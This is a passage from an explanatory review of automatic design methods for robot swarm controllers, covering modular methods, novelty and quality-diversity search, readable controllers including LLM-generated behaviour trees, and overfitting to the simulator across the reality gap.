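### Missions and robots that the modules do not fit

The main objection to modular design is that someone has to write the modules. Hasselmann points out that this takes expertise in swarm robotics, which makes modular methods harder to set up than neuroevolution. The modules also depend on the robot's hardware, as the loss of phototaxis in TuttiFrutti shows. If no module provides a movement that a mission needs, running more simulations won't help.

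Supporters reply that experts do this work once for each type of robot and can then reuse the modules for many missions. The five missions in the study by Francesca and colleagues test this fairly in one respect, because the five researchers who defined them did not know which design methods the study would compare, and nobody adapted Vanilla to the missions. Francesca and colleagues conclude that Vanilla's modules are generally appropriate for robots of this type.

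The missions nevertheless had to fit a template. The researchers could place up to three black or white patches on a grey floor, a lamp on one side of the arena and up to five obstacles. Vanilla has a condition for each of the three floor colours and two behaviours for the lamp. The study therefore shows that the modules suit missions built from the cues they were written to use. It provides less evidence of how well they would work in a field or a collapsed building. All seven AutoMoDe methods that Ligot and colleagues listed in 2020 were also for the e-puck, so by then there was little evidence of how much work a different robot would require.

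When a modular method does badly, it is also hard to tell whether it lacks a module. In the mission where robots have to form a connected network, Vanilla's controller did worse on real e-pucks than EvoStick's. Vanilla may have lacked a module for keeping a set distance from neighbours, but at least part of the problem was its search, because Chocolate did significantly better with the same modules. Before paying experts to write a new module, a user could therefore try a better search algorithm or ask a person to build a controller from the existing modules. If neither produces a good result, a missing module is more likely.

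The most ambitious reply to the objection is to generate the modules automatically. Arlequin does this for the behaviours, and a later method, Nata, does it for the transition rules as well. Hasselmann tested Nata on three missions, in simulation and on real robots. Generating modules automatically reduces the expertise needed at the start, but people can learn somewhat less from the finished controller. In a Chocolate machine, the reader can see from a state's label, such as "phototaxis", what the robot is meant to do. If the state contains an evolved network, the reader can see when the robot enters that state but may have to watch the robot to find out what it does there.

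## Searching for a collection of different swarm behaviours

The design methods described so far simulate thousands of controllers and keep one. The rejected controllers show what else the same robots can do. Some researchers therefore search for a repertoire, a collection of controllers that each make the swarm behave differently.

### Rewarding novelty

Novelty search replaces the objective function with a score for being different. The designer chooses some measurements of the swarm's behaviour, such as the mean distance between robots and their mean speed. Every simulated controller then becomes a point in a space with one axis per measurement. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, give the novelty of a controller x as

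ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed from i = 1 to k,

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest of the other points and dist is usually the straight-line distance. The other points are the current population and an archive of earlier behaviours.

Suppose both measurements run from 0 to 1, k is 2, and there are three earlier controllers, at (0.2, 0.1), (0.3, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.9). A new controller at (0.25, 0.1) is 0.05 from each of the first two, so its novelty is 0.05. One at (0.2, 0.5) has a novelty of about 0.41. The algorithm favours the second new controller as a parent for further controllers, even if it does nothing useful. As similar behaviours accumulate, their novelty falls and the search shifts to different ones.

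Gomes and colleagues first tried novelty search on aggregation, with seven simulated robots in a 3 m by 3 m arena. They evolved neural networks with NEAT and compared novelty search with an ordinary search for a high score, running each 30 times. One version of novelty search measured the robots' mean distance from the centre of the group every five seconds, a second counted the clusters, and a third did both. The third version's best scores did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary search, although it never used the score to choose parents.

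The measurements affected which behaviours the search found. When the search measured distance from the centre, robots often drove to the walls first and gathered later. The ordinary search rarely found such strategies because driving to the walls initially spreads the robots out and lowers the score. When the search measured the number of clusters, robots learned to follow one another until they formed a single moving line. Gomes and colleagues attribute the difference to conflation, where two visibly different behaviours have nearly the same measurements. A search that only counts clusters cannot distinguish a swarm scattered along the walls from one scattered across the floor, so it does not reward robots for finding the walls.

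Their other task shows when ignoring the score helps. Five robots had to share a charging station that held one robot at a time. Each robot started with 1,000 units of energy and used 5 per second when still and 10 at full speed, and each trial lasted 250 seconds. The number of survivors made up 90% of the score and average energy the other 10%. Robots that never find the station earn 0.04 points if they stand still and 0.02 if they drive at full speed, so the score initially favours standing still, even though this guarantees that every robot runs out of energy after 200 seconds. The ordinary search came close to the maximum score in ten of its 30 runs, but in another ten it never found a controller that let even one robot survive consistently.

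Novelty search with two measurements, the number of survivors and their average energy, consistently found controllers that kept four or five robots alive. When Gomes and colleagues added speed and distance from the station, the results became significantly worse, because the search could keep finding new combinations of speed and distance in which no more than one robot survived. Adding measurements therefore describes behaviour in more detail, but it also lets the search find more behaviours that are new but not useful.

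### Keeping the best controller in each cell

Quality-diversity search looks for behaviours that are both different and good. A widely used method is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) describe in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The designer chooses a score and a few measurements, and divides each measurement into ranges to form a grid. The algorithm then works as follows:

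1. It generates random controllers, simulates them and places each in the cell that matches its measurements. If several belong in one cell, it keeps the one with the highest score.
2. It picks a controller from the grid at random, alters a copy and simulates the copy.
3. It puts the copy in the matching cell if that cell is empty or its occupant has a lower score. Otherwise, it discards the copy.
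4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the simulations run out.

In this invented grid, the score is the percentage of time without collisions.

| Mean speed | Robots under 0.5 m apart | 0.5 to 1 m apart | Over 1 m apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.04 m/s | 92 | 95 | empty |
| 0.04 to 0.08 m/s | 61 | 80 | 88 |
| Over 0.08 m/s | empty | 55 | 74 |

The algorithm copies the controller that scores 61 and alters the copy. The altered copy keeps the robots 0.45 m apart at 0.09 m/s. It scores only 40, but the algorithm stores it because its cell is empty. Next, an altered copy of the controller that scores 88 keeps the robots 0.9 m apart at 0.07 m/s and scores 84. It replaces the controller that scores 80 in the middle cell, although its parent came from a different cell. A third copy also belongs in the middle cell, but the algorithm discards it because its score of 77 is lower than 84.

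Only the cell for slow robots that are far apart is still empty. According to Mouret and Clune, a cell can be empty either because no controller produces the behaviour or because the search has failed to find one that does. The second reason is more likely here, because robots that spread out and then stood still would belong in that cell.

### A repertoire for drones

In *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms* (2020), Engebraaten, Moen and colleagues used MAP-Elites to generate behaviours for simulated drones that simultaneously survey an area, maintain a radio network and locate a radio transmitter. Engebraaten and most of the team worked at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. They want an operator to be able to choose from a stored repertoire of behaviours when priorities change. The group had introduced this approach in *Evolving a Repertoire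 of Controllers for a Multi-function Swarm* (2018).

Each drone calculates its velocity from eight inputs: its six nearest neighbours, the neighbouring square that the swarm has visited least, and the average estimate of the transmitter's position. Four numbers per input determine how strongly that input attracts or repels the drone and at what distance. A controller is therefore a list of 32 numbers, three of which have no effect.

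The grid has one axis for performance in each task, with 10 × 100 × 10 = 10,000 cells. In each cell, MAP-Elites keeps the controller with the weakest forces, which should move the drones most gently. Eight searches each tested 40,000 controllers and filled an average of 2,031 cells.

Many of these cells were filled by luck. A controller's measurements vary from run to run, but MAP-Elites never simulates a stored controller again, so one that reaches an unusual cell by chance stays there until a gentler one replaces it. Engebraaten and colleagues simulated every stored controller another 100 times and rebuilt the grids from the averages.

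| Simulations per controller during the search | Cells filled at first | Cells filled after the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,937 | 700 |
| 5 | 1,957 | 724 |
| 10 | 1,841 | 743 |

The missing controllers still worked, but their average behaviour put them in the same cells as other controllers. Engebraaten and colleagues suspect that MAP-Elites favours controllers whose behaviour varies widely, since these have more chances of a lucky result. If so, the most unusual controllers in a repertoire may also be the least repeatable and need the most re-testing before use.

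The researchers also removed one input at a time and repeated the search. Without the nearest-neighbour input, only one of eight repertoires contained a controller that was good at maintaining a large network. An approver can use such a comparison to see which abilities depend on a particular sensor.

A repertoire also makes approval harder because there may be hundreds of controllers to approve, as well as the switches between them. Engebraaten and colleagues examined 16 controllers closely, which allow 240 switches. They show four of these, each averaged over 1,000 simulations. The swarm settled into the new behaviour after a temporary disturbance, but an average cannot show whether two drones came dangerously close in one of the runs.

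### Repertoires as building blocks

A repertoire can also supply parts for larger controllers. In *A Quality-Diversity Approach to Evolving a Repertoire of Diverse Behaviour-Trees*, Montague, Hart and colleagues evolved behaviour trees for three parts of a foraging mission: moving towards food, moving towards the nest, and moving closer together. They tested each tree in ten 20-second ARGoS simulations of nine wheeled robots.

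Their grid sorted trees by the balance between forward and backward movement, the balance between clockwise and anticlockwise turns, and the ratio of conditions to actions. MAP-Elites produced larger and more varied repertoires than two ordinary evolutionary searches, and its best trees performed just as well. One of the ordinary searches, which chose a task at random each time it compared trees, came surprisingly close to MAP-Elites.

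The third measurement describes the program rather than the swarm. Adding a condition that doesn't change what any robot does can still move a tree to another cell, so some of the variety in these repertoires may be only in the programs.

Montague, Hart and Paechter (2024), in *A Hierarchical Approach to Evolving Behaviour-Trees for Swarm Control*, then evolved a higher-level tree that used such a repertoire for a complete foraging task. This tree outperformed trees evolved directly from simple movements and conditions. The paper also describes work in which Gomes and others evolved a repertoire of general swarm behaviours without a task or sub-tasks in mind, for later use in several tasks.

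Nata, the AutoMoDe method that generates its own modules, has a similar aim. Hasselmann reports that Nata, like Arlequin, outperformed neuroevolution and crossed the reality gap "relatively better".

### From simulated discoveries to real robots

In *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning*, Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025) asked which group behaviours a given robot can produce. They used eight small two-wheeled robots that cost about $80 each. Each robot runs essentially the kind of controller that Gauci's team had used for aggregation, which has four parameters and relies on a single sensor that detects robots ahead.

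Mattson and colleagues trained a neural network on 6,000 simulated videos of random controllers instead of choosing measurements by hand. They made two altered copies of each video by cropping and rotating it. The network learned to produce similar lists of numbers for both copies and different lists for different videos. Novelty search then used the distance between these lists. After 5,000 simulations, a clustering algorithm selected ten representative controllers.

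In three searches, this method found three recognisable behaviours: gathering, spreading out, and driving in a ring. Novelty search with five hand-written measurements, including average speed and group rotation, never found spreading out. However, each learned description contains 512 numbers with no stated meaning. A person can read "mean speed: 0.09 m/s" on a grid's axis, but has to watch the videos to find out what the learned numbers distinguish.

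To make the simulator more realistic, the team made the real robots collide and adjusted the simulated friction until the results looked alike. They also fitted bumpers and a better distance sensor, and limited the speed to 9 cm/s because the robots often missed one another when driving faster. Across both kinds of measurement, the searches returned 60 controllers, of which 30 produced a recognisable behaviour. Of these 30, 20 worked unchanged on the real robots at the first attempt and 27 within three attempts.

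"Within three attempts" is a generous test, because a controller that works in only one run out of three would pass it about 70% of the time. Mattson and colleagues also judged success by whether the group behaviour appeared, not by how closely the robots followed their simulated paths.

When they repeated the searches in the original simulator, 18 controllers produced recognisable behaviours, but only five worked on the robots within three attempts. None of the controllers for two additional behaviours, milling and wall following, worked at all. Robots in that simulator slid along walls and past each other without friction, which real robots could not do. Part of the improvement probably came from driving more slowly, since the original simulator also allowed speeds at which the real sensors were unreliable.

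Mattson and colleagues conclude that their robots cannot mill or follow walls. Their evidence does not establish this, because they tested only the few controllers that the searches returned, and another controller might work.

### What a map tells an approver

A filled cell is useful evidence because it comes with a controller that anyone can rerun. If a search finds a controller that makes the robots crowd against a wall, the approver knows these robots can do that, even if nobody has chosen a mission yet. The map shows that the behaviour is possible, but not how likely a particular design method is to produce it.

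An empty cell is much weaker evidence than a filled one. In the third of Mattson's searches with the improved simulator, none of the ten selected controllers drove the robots in a ring, although the first two searches had both found controllers that did. An approver who saw only the third search might have concluded that the robots couldn't drive in a ring.

MAP-Elites can also discard the behaviours an approver is looking for. In the invented grid, the search replaces a controller that causes frequent collisions as soon as it finds a safer one with the same spacing and speed. To look for dangerous behaviour, one could reverse the score and keep the worst controller in each cell, or make the hazard an axis, for example the smallest gap between any two robots. Someone still has to think of the hazard first, as with penalties in an objective function.

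The map also covers only one type of controller, so a repertoire built from Chocolate's modules gives little indication of what the same e-pucks could do if a neural network controlled them.

### Measuring how alike two behaviours are

Novelty search needs a number for how different two behaviours are. In *How Swarms Differ*, Jesus and Kuckling (2026) tested whether existing measurements provide a sensible one. They simulated six behaviours (two kinds of flocking, two kinds of random movement, aggregation and dispersion) and compared them using four published sets of measurements and four ways of calculating similarity. Two of the calculations came from *Generic Behaviour Similarity Measures for Evolutionary Swarm Robotics* (2013), which was written for this purpose.

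One combination paired eight measurements of the whole group with cosine similarity, a standard formula for comparing lists of numbers. It gave aggregation and dispersion, which are often treated as opposites, a similarity of 0.86, where 1 means identical. The two kinds of flocking, which should have been most alike, scored only 0.83. A novelty search that used this combination could reward finding a second kind of flocking more than discovering that the robots can disperse.

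Combined state count, a calculation designed for swarms, did not always help. It divides each measurement into low, medium and high, and compares how often the robots are in each resulting state. With the eight group measurements, it clearly separated flocking from aggregation. When Jesus and Kuckling used the robots' individual positions and velocities instead, it gave a smaller difference between aggregation and dispersion (0.02) than between the two kinds of flocking (0.08).

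Averaging can hide differences just as easily. Robots packed together in the middle of an arena have the same average position as robots spread evenly around its edge. Sampled average state, the second calculation from the 2013 work, averages each measurement over all the robots within successive time windows, so it would give the same result for both swarms if it used only their positions.

Jesus and Kuckling also trained a classifier to identify the behaviour from its measurements. With the best set of measurements, it identified 49% of new examples correctly, and with the worst 35%, compared with 17% for guessing. Each example lasted only half a second, and longer ones might give better results, since robots that have just begun to gather may look much like robots that have just begun to disperse. But the simulated robots were points without mass, moving at constant speed in an empty arena,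 and the behaviours of real robots, with noisy sensors and collisions, are unlikely to be easier to tell apart.

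## Making a controller that people can read

The classifier trained by Jesus and Kuckling used only the robots' movements. An approver who can read the controller can also use it as evidence. Few controllers are as easy to read as the aggregation rule, which has a single if-then-else statement. Larger readable controllers are usually state machines, behaviour trees or lists of rules.

### One task in two forms

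A simple program for the gathering mission makes a robot explore until the floor beneath it is black and then stop. If another robot pushes it off the black disc, it explores again. The state machine for this program has two states, "exploration" and "stop". A black-floor transition leads from "exploration" to "stop" and a grey-floor transition leads back, both with a probability of 1.

In a behaviour tree, the robot starts at the root in every control step and works through the branches from left to right. At the end of each branch is either a condition to check or an action to perform. Each node returns one of three results to the node above it: success, failure or "running", which means that an action is still in progress. The nodes in between use these results to decide what comes next:

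- A selector tries its children in order until one returns success or "running".
- A sequence goes on to its next child only if the previous one returned success.
- A sequence with memory does the same, but in the next step it resumes at the child that was still running.

The tree for the gathering task is a sequence with memory that has two selectors below it. The first selector contains the condition "black floor?" followed by the action "exploration". The second contains "grey floor?" followed by "stop". Read from left to right, the tree means "explore until the floor is black, then stop until it is grey".

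The table follows one robot through five steps. Between steps 3 and 4, another robot pushes it off the disc.

| Step | Floor | State machine | Behaviour tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grey | Explores | "Black?" fails, so the robot explores |
| 2 | Black | Explores for one more step, then changes state | "Black?" succeeds and "grey?" fails, so the robot stops |
| 3 | Black | Stops | Resumes at "grey?", which fails, so the robot stays still |
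| 4 | Grey | Stays still, then changes state | "Grey?" succeeds, the tree ends and no action runs |
| 5 | Grey | Explores | Starts again at "black?", which fails, so the robot explores |

The tree stops the robot one step earlier, because a Chocolate state machine sets the wheel speeds before it checks its transitions. At 0.12 m/s, the difference is 1.2 cm. In step 4, the robot stands still in both versions. The state machine remains in "stop", whereas the tree runs no action, and an e-puck without an action doesn't move.

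### What Maple's trees can and cannot express

Ligot and colleagues gave Maple, the AutoMoDe method that builds behaviour trees, the same modules and search algorithm as Chocolate, so that any difference in performance would come from the form of the controller. Like the gathering tree, every Maple tree has a sequence with memory at the top and up to four selectors below it, each containing one condition and one behaviour.

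This is a small part of what behaviour trees normally allow. In other kinds of robotics, an action such as grasping an object ends in success or failure, and the result determines what the tree runs next. "Exploration" and "attraction" have no natural end, and an e-puck could not detect one if they did, so Maple's behaviours only ever return "running" and a condition has to end each of them.

Ligot and colleagues tested Maple on two missions with 20 e-pucks and a limit of 120 seconds. One was the foraging mission with two black discs and a white nest. In the other, aggregation, the robots had to gather on one of two black discs, each 0.6 m across. The score was

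F = max(N₁, N₂) / N,

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of robots on the two discs at the end and N is the size of the swarm.

Maple, Chocolate and EvoStick each designed ten controllers per mission, with 50,000 simulation runs per design. Each controller then ran once in simulation and once on the real robots. Maple and Chocolate performed similarly in both settings. Both did worse on the robots than in simulation, but EvoStick's performance dropped more, and on the robots it did significantly worse than the other two in both missions. Ligot and colleagues conclude that the modules make these controllers robust and that the controller's form is secondary. The comparison supports this well for two missions, since Maple changed the form and kept the modules.

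The controller's form made more difference in tests that varied the number of simulation runs. With 5,000 runs per design, Maple did better than Chocolate on both missions. With 200,000, Chocolate did better at foraging and the two were about equal at aggregation. A full-sized Maple tree has 6⁴ × 6⁴, or about 1.7 million, possible structures, compared with the 1.6 × 10²³ counted for Chocolate. A short search is therefore more likely to find a good one for Maple.

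Chocolate won at foraging with a strategy that Maple's trees cannot express. Its robots searched only the grey floor, where the black discs lie, and left the nest at once if they wandered into it. This strategy needs two exits from "exploration". Black floor must trigger "go to the light", which takes the robot home, and the white floor of the nest must trigger "go away from the light". A Chocolate state can have up to four exits, but only one condition can end a Maple behaviour, so Maple's robots also searched inside the nest.

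One variant of Maple could negate a condition, so that "not grey" covered both black and white. With it, Ligot and colleagues wrote a tree by hand that searched only the grey floor. The tree worked only if the grey-floor condition had a probability of exactly 1, and slightly lower values produced a very different and inefficient behaviour. The robot checks the condition ten times a second. At a probability of 0.95, "grey floor" fails by chance in one step out of 20, so "not grey" comes true on grey floor and ends the exploration after two seconds on average. In the gathering tree, the same 0.95 on "black floor" would only make a few robots stop a tenth of a second late. Someone reading the two trees could easily miss this difference, because the number is the same in both.

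### Rules generated by a grammar

GESwarm produces a list of rules. *Evolution of Self-Organized Task Specialization in Robot Swarms* (Ferrante, Turgut and colleagues, 2015) describes each rule as having preconditions, behaviours during which the rule applies, actions and a probability. An invented example is "if the robot is on the slope and carrying an item, and is driving away from the light, drop the item with probability 0.9".

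A formal grammar lists the permitted ways to complete each part of a rule. For instance, a precondition about location can become "in the nest" or "on the slope". Evolution changes the sequence of choices, not the grammar, so mutation can produce a bad rule but not an unreadable one.

Ferrante and colleagues used this method to study how division of labour evolves. Teams of four simulated robots had to bring items from the top of a slope to a nest at the bottom. Robots climbed at 0.015 m/s, while a dropped item slid down at 1 m/s and stopped in a storage area. Teams therefore did better when some robots stayed at the top and dropped items while others stayed below and collected them, as some leafcutter ants do. The researchers carried out 22 evolutionary runs of 2,000 generations, which took three months on a computer cluster, and reported that this specialisation could evolve from three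 basic movements and a few simple actions. All the robots in a team had identical rules, and teams were selected only on their overall performance.

The rules also included two memory variables, and evolution determined what each one meant. To understand the condition "if memory 1 is on", a reader has to find every rule that changes memory 1. In an earlier test on foraging, Ferrante, Duenez-Guzman and colleagues (2013) found that behaviours evolved with GESwarm could outperform a hand-coded one in simulation, so making rules readable does not have to reduce performance.

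The forms differ in what they show at a glance.

| Form | Easy to see | Harder to see |
|---|---|---|
| If-then-else rule | The response to every sensor reading | How several robots affect one another |
| State machine | What can end each behaviour and what follows it | Which transition wins when several conditions are true |
| Behaviour tree | The order in which the robot checks conditions | Which branch the tree remembers, and when no action runs |
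| Grammar-generated rules | When the robot may take an action | The meaning of evolved memory variables |

### Branches that do nothing

An automatically designed controller can contain parts that have no effect, because the search selects controllers only by their score and removing them wouldn't raise it. These parts mislead a reader who assumes that everything in the controller has a purpose.

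The gathering tree shows how easily this happens. If an ordinary sequence replaces the sequence with memory, the robot starts at "black floor?" at every step. It then reaches "grey floor?" only when the floor is black, so that condition is never true. Deleting the condition would not change what any robot does.

Ligot and colleagues found a more damaging case in a variant of Maple that could put conditions and behaviours in any position. If a behaviour came first in a branch, the robot had no way to stop it before the end of the run. In many of the foraging controllers, this behaviour was "exploration". Such a tree may contain sensible branches further to the right for finding the nest, but the robots never reach them, so the swarm performs about as well as one that wanders at random.

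A reader can also miss a behaviour because it has no module of its own in the tree. In four of the variants, most of the aggregation controllers had no "stop" module, but the robots did stop. The search had produced controllers that stopped the robots by using steps in which no action runs.

Software can find some useless parts, such as a state that no transition leads to, without running the controller. For the rest, an approver can have the simulator count how often each branch runs. A count of zero calls for caution, because the branch may depend on something that the simulated arena lacks. For example, a condition that checks for white floor is never met in an arena without any, but it might be met the first time a robot drives over a painted line.

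### Recovering rules from a swarm's movements

Sometimes the controller isn't available, for example because the swarm belongs to someone else or consists of animals. In *Automatic Extraction of Understandable Controllers from Video Observations of Swarm behaviors*, Alharthi, Abdallah and Hauert (2022) tried to work out a swarm's controller from its movements alone.

The method describes the observed swarm with eight measurements over time, including its centre, its radius and the average distance between nearest neighbours. An evolutionary algorithm then searches for a behaviour tree that produces similar measurements in simulation. Each tree combines three of nine behaviours, such as moving towards neighbours, avoiding collisions, moving at random and heading north-east.

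To test the method, Alharthi and colleagues generated 100 random trees, simulated each with 20 robots for 100 seconds and gave the method the resulting trajectories. It recovered 75 of the trees exactly. The number fell to 70 for trees with four behaviours, 57 with five and 43 with six.

These figures come from favourable conditions. The method received simulated positions, which lack the tracking errors of real footage, and every hidden tree was built from behaviours it already knew. Three behaviours allow at most 9³ = 729 trees, and the search could test up to 1,500 candidates, so simulating every tree once would have taken less work. Six behaviours allow up to 531,441 trees, so the 43 exact recoveries are more impressive.

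The method missed random motion in 22 of the 37 trees that contained it, and in 18 of those 22 it identified collision avoidance instead. Alharthi and colleagues explain that robots which approach their neighbours and then back away can look as if they are moving at random. The two trees would probably produce different behaviour in a sparser swarm, where a robot that only avoids collisions has no neighbours to avoid. A recovered tree can therefore reproduce everything in the recording but fail to predict how the robots will behave in the next mission. Jesus and Kuckling also cite *Ghost swarms*, in which Alharthi's group turned to learning swarm rules from changes in the environment alone.

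### Controllers from language models

Large language models offer a new way to produce readable controllers because they can turn an ordinary sentence into a structured program. Two systems from May 2026 use these models at different times.

In *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026), a language model writes the controller before the mission. Software first translates a spoken or typed command into English, and a safety classifier rejects commands it flags as dangerous or out of scope. The language model then writes a behaviour tree, using only actions and conditions from a fixed list. Finally, a parser, an ordinary program that checks the structure of the text, rejects the tree if it is malformed or contains anything not on the list.

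Majeed and Majid compared eleven open models small enough to run on modest hardware. They then trained one, Falcon3-Instruct-10B, on 2,063 artificial pairs of commands and trees and tested it on 50 new commands.

| Examples in the prompt | Valid trees before training | Valid trees after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 72% |
| One | 86% | 92% |
| Two | 94% | 98% |

A tree counts as valid if the parser accepts it, even if it doesn't do what the user asked. Suppose a model writes the gathering tree with "black floor?" and "grey floor?" swapped. The parser would accept it, but every robot would come to rest on the grey floor. Majeed and Majid's other measure, similarity to a reference text, would barely change, because the swapped tree's text is so close to the correct one. They acknowledge these limits and leave scoring trees by task success and testing on real robots to future work.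 Their system runs in Violet, a lightweight simulator, and they did not test the safety classifier separately. A person who read the swapped tree would probably notice the error, which is a good reason to have the model write something readable.

In *LLM-Foraging* (Li, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026), people wrote the controller, and a language model makes some of the decisions during the mission. The controller builds on an existing state machine for robots that collect items and bring them to a central zone. Each robot queries its own language model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, after delivering an item, after returning empty-handed and after searching for 60 seconds without success. At the central zone, the model chooses between going back to the last find, following a virtual trail and searching at random. During a search, it chooses between continuing and returning. If the answer is late or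 is not one of these options, the robot uses the state machine's original rule.

Li and colleagues tested teams of four to ten TurtleBot3 robots, only in simulation, in 36 combinations of team size, arena size and item layout, with ten 20-minute trials of each. The swarm with the language model collected more items than the swarm with the original controller in 33 of the combinations, and 70% more on average across all 36. The gain was 142% when the items lay in clusters and 19% when they were scattered at random.

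A genetic algorithm had tuned the original controller's seven parameters for only one of the 36 combinations, which put it at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the 70% partly reflects this, and estimate that tuning for every combination would have taken about 21,600 hours. A comparison with a simple fixed rule, such as "go back if there were several items at the last find", would also have been useful, because it would show how much of the gain requires a language model.

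The model was reliable in the narrow sense that only three of 53,189 calls fell back on the original rule. Calls took 6.6 seconds on average, long enough for a robot at its top speed of 0.3 m/s to drive about two metres. Li and colleagues expect this delay to be a serious constraint on real hardware.

An approver can read LLM-Foraging's state machine and the list of options at each decision, which together limit what a robot can do. But a neural network chooses among those options. The model also outputs a short reason, which the system logs but doesn't use. In the published example, part of the reason given for returning to the last find is that the robot "is set to use site fidelity", the system's term for that option. The prompt printed beside it lists site fidelity as one of three options but contains no such setting. A readable reason can therefore be wrong about why the model chose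 an option.

### Does readable mean predictable?

In Robohub's *Robots can now learn to swarm on the go*, the roboticist Alan Winfield calls behaviour trees that evolved on the robots "transparent" and contrasts them with deep learning, where it is almost impossible to find out why a system made a bad decision. His claim is about explaining a decision afterwards, when the investigator knows what the robot sensed. Predicting a swarm's behaviour, however, requires working out beforehand what each robot will sense, which depends on what the other robots do.

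*Temperament Engineering* (Hunt, 2026) proposes giving each robot a few settings between 0 and 1, such as "boldness = 0.2", which determine how it weighs risk against reward, whatever kind of controller it has. Hunt argues that an operator can predict the "qualitative shape" of a robot's behaviour from such a setting alone. This is plausible for one robot, but in a group, a few bold robots might draw cautious ones into danger if the controller also makes robots follow their neighbours, and an operator could not foresee this from any single setting. Hunt's own procedure includes testing the settings in increasingly complete scenarios, up to a rehearsal of the whole mission.

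Experiments on readable controllers have mostly measured something other than readability. Alharthi and colleagues give readability as a reason for using behaviour trees, but they measured how often a search recovered the right tree. Majeed and Majid give the same reason, but they measured how often a parser accepted a tree. Neither team asked people to read a controller and predict what the swarm would do.

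Maple's aggregation mission suggests that such predictions can fail even for the simplest controllers. The rule "explore until the floor is black, then stop" is easy to understand. It gathers the swarm on a single black disc, apart from the robots stuck behind others at the edge, but it splits the swarm when there are two discs, because nothing makes a robot prefer the fuller one. If all 20 robots reached a disc and each was equally likely to end up on either, the fuller disc would hold just under 12 on average. Ligot and colleagues used essentially this rule as a baseline. Their automatically designed controllers beat it in simulation, but even the best median score was 0.65, or 13 robots out of 20, and no method got the real robots to gather on one disc.

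To test the claim directly, researchers could show people a controller and an arena, ask them where the robots will be after two minutes and what might go wrong, and compare their answers with simulations. The test would need a control group who see only the mission and the objective function, because anyone who knows that the robots are supposed to gather on black can guess that they will without reading the controller.

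## Estimating in simulation how a controller will do on real robots

People who cannot tell from a controller how a swarm will behave can run the controller in simulation and use its score to forecast how it will do on real robots. Because of the reality gap, the forecast is often too high. A swarm that scores 15,000 in simulation and 6,000 on real robots has lost 60% of its score. Some controllers lose a far larger share than others, so a controller that outscores another in simulation can score below it on the robots. Ligot and Birattari call this a rank inversion. It undermines offline design, because the algorithm chooses controllers by their simulated scores.

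### Overfitting the simulator

The leading explanation is overfitting, which AutoMoDe should reduce by restricting controllers to ready-made modules. An algorithm that compares thousands of candidates is likely to find some that benefit from the simulator's errors. For example, robots in ARGoS slip along walls more easily than real e-pucks do. An evolved network might use this to slide robots along the wall towards the black disc, but real robots running the same network would get stuck.

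A poster by Ligot, Hasselmann and colleagues, also called *Automatic Design of Robot Swarms*, compares simulation to the training set and the real world to the test set, the fresh data statisticians use to check a model. In his doctoral thesis, Ligot likewise describes the reality gap as a generalisation problem.

Statisticians explain overfitting by splitting a method's error into parts. Suppose that a measurement y equals a true value f(x) plus random noise with variance σ², and that the method fits a curve g to a random sample of such measurements. Its expected squared error at a new point x is

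E[(y − g(x))²] = bias² + variance + σ²,

where bias = E[g(x)] − f(x) and variance = E[(g(x) − E[g(x)])²]. The bias is the distance between the average prediction and the truth, and the variance measures how much the prediction changes from one sample to the next. No method can reduce σ².

Suppose the true value is 10, and a flexible method predicts 6, 10 and 14 from three different samples. Its predictions average 10, so its bias is zero, but its variance is 10.7. A rigid method predicts 7, 8 and 9, which are all too low. Its squared bias is 4 and its variance is 0.7. Leaving noise aside, the rigid method's total error is 4.7, less than half that of the flexible method.

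Hasselmann and colleagues explain that AutoMoDe restricts the design space, the set of behaviours a method can produce, which adds some bias but reduces variance. If this reasoning holds, a restricted method may score lower in simulation but should lose less performance on real robots, as Chocolate did in the 2021 comparison with neuroevolution. However, too much restriction would rule out useful behaviour.

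### Where the analogy is loose

In the textbook case of overfitting, the training and test data come from the same source and the problem arises because the sample is small, so more data reduces it. A simulator can produce more runs, but they all contain the same simulator errors. Extra runs may even do harm by giving the algorithm more time to exploit those errors. Ligot and Birattari call this overdesign and suggest stopping the search early to prevent it.

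The variance in the formula is also an average over many samples, whereas a design algorithm normally works with one simulator. And the formula applies to squared prediction errors, so it does not directly give the number of points a swarm will lose.

It is also unclear how to measure the size of a design space. EvoStick adjusts 50 weights, while Chocolate chooses among more than 10¹⁶ structures, so counting options doesn't show which is more flexible. The argument depends on how many different behaviours each method can produce, which is much harder to count.

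### Noise and random starting positions

The standard precaution is to randomize the simulation. At every control step, the simulator adds a random error to each sensor reading and wheel speed, and each run starts with the robots in new positions. A controller that works only with one exact reading or one lucky arrangement then scores badly on average.

*Noise and The Reality Gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995) studied how much noise to add to a simulation. The researchers simulated the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, using measurements from the real machine, and evolved neural networks for avoiding obstacles and seeking light. The networks transferred best to the real robot when the simulated noise was about as strong as the real noise, and did worse when there was no noise or much more of it. Too much noise can hurt because a network may come to depend on it, for instance if random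 jolts free the simulated robot from corners.

Adding random noise to a simulation doesn't protect against errors that always go in the same direction. If a simulated wall is too slippery, for example, it is too slippery in every run, so the error doesn't average out over time as random errors in wheel speed do. Hasselmann and colleagues used both noise and random starting positions with every method they compared, and the neural networks still did badly on real robots.

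### Adding transferability to the search

Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, describe a way to tell the algorithm where its simulator is unreliable:

1. The algorithm describes each candidate controller with a few numbers, such as how often the robot touches a wall.
2. Experimenters run a few candidates on the real robot and measure how far each result differs from the simulation.
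3. From these tests, the algorithm builds a transferability function, which estimates how well the simulation matches reality for candidates that have not run on the robot.
4. The search favours candidates that have both a high simulated score and a high estimated transferability. From time to time, experimenters test more candidates and the algorithm updates its estimates.

Suppose two controllers that often touched the wall each lost 60% of their simulated score when tested on real robots. The algorithm would then predict a large loss for an untested controller that scores 15,000 in simulation with similar wall contact, and might select one that scores 12,000 in open space instead. It needs to consider the simulated score as well as the predicted loss, because random motion transfers to real robots almost perfectly even when it scores poorly.

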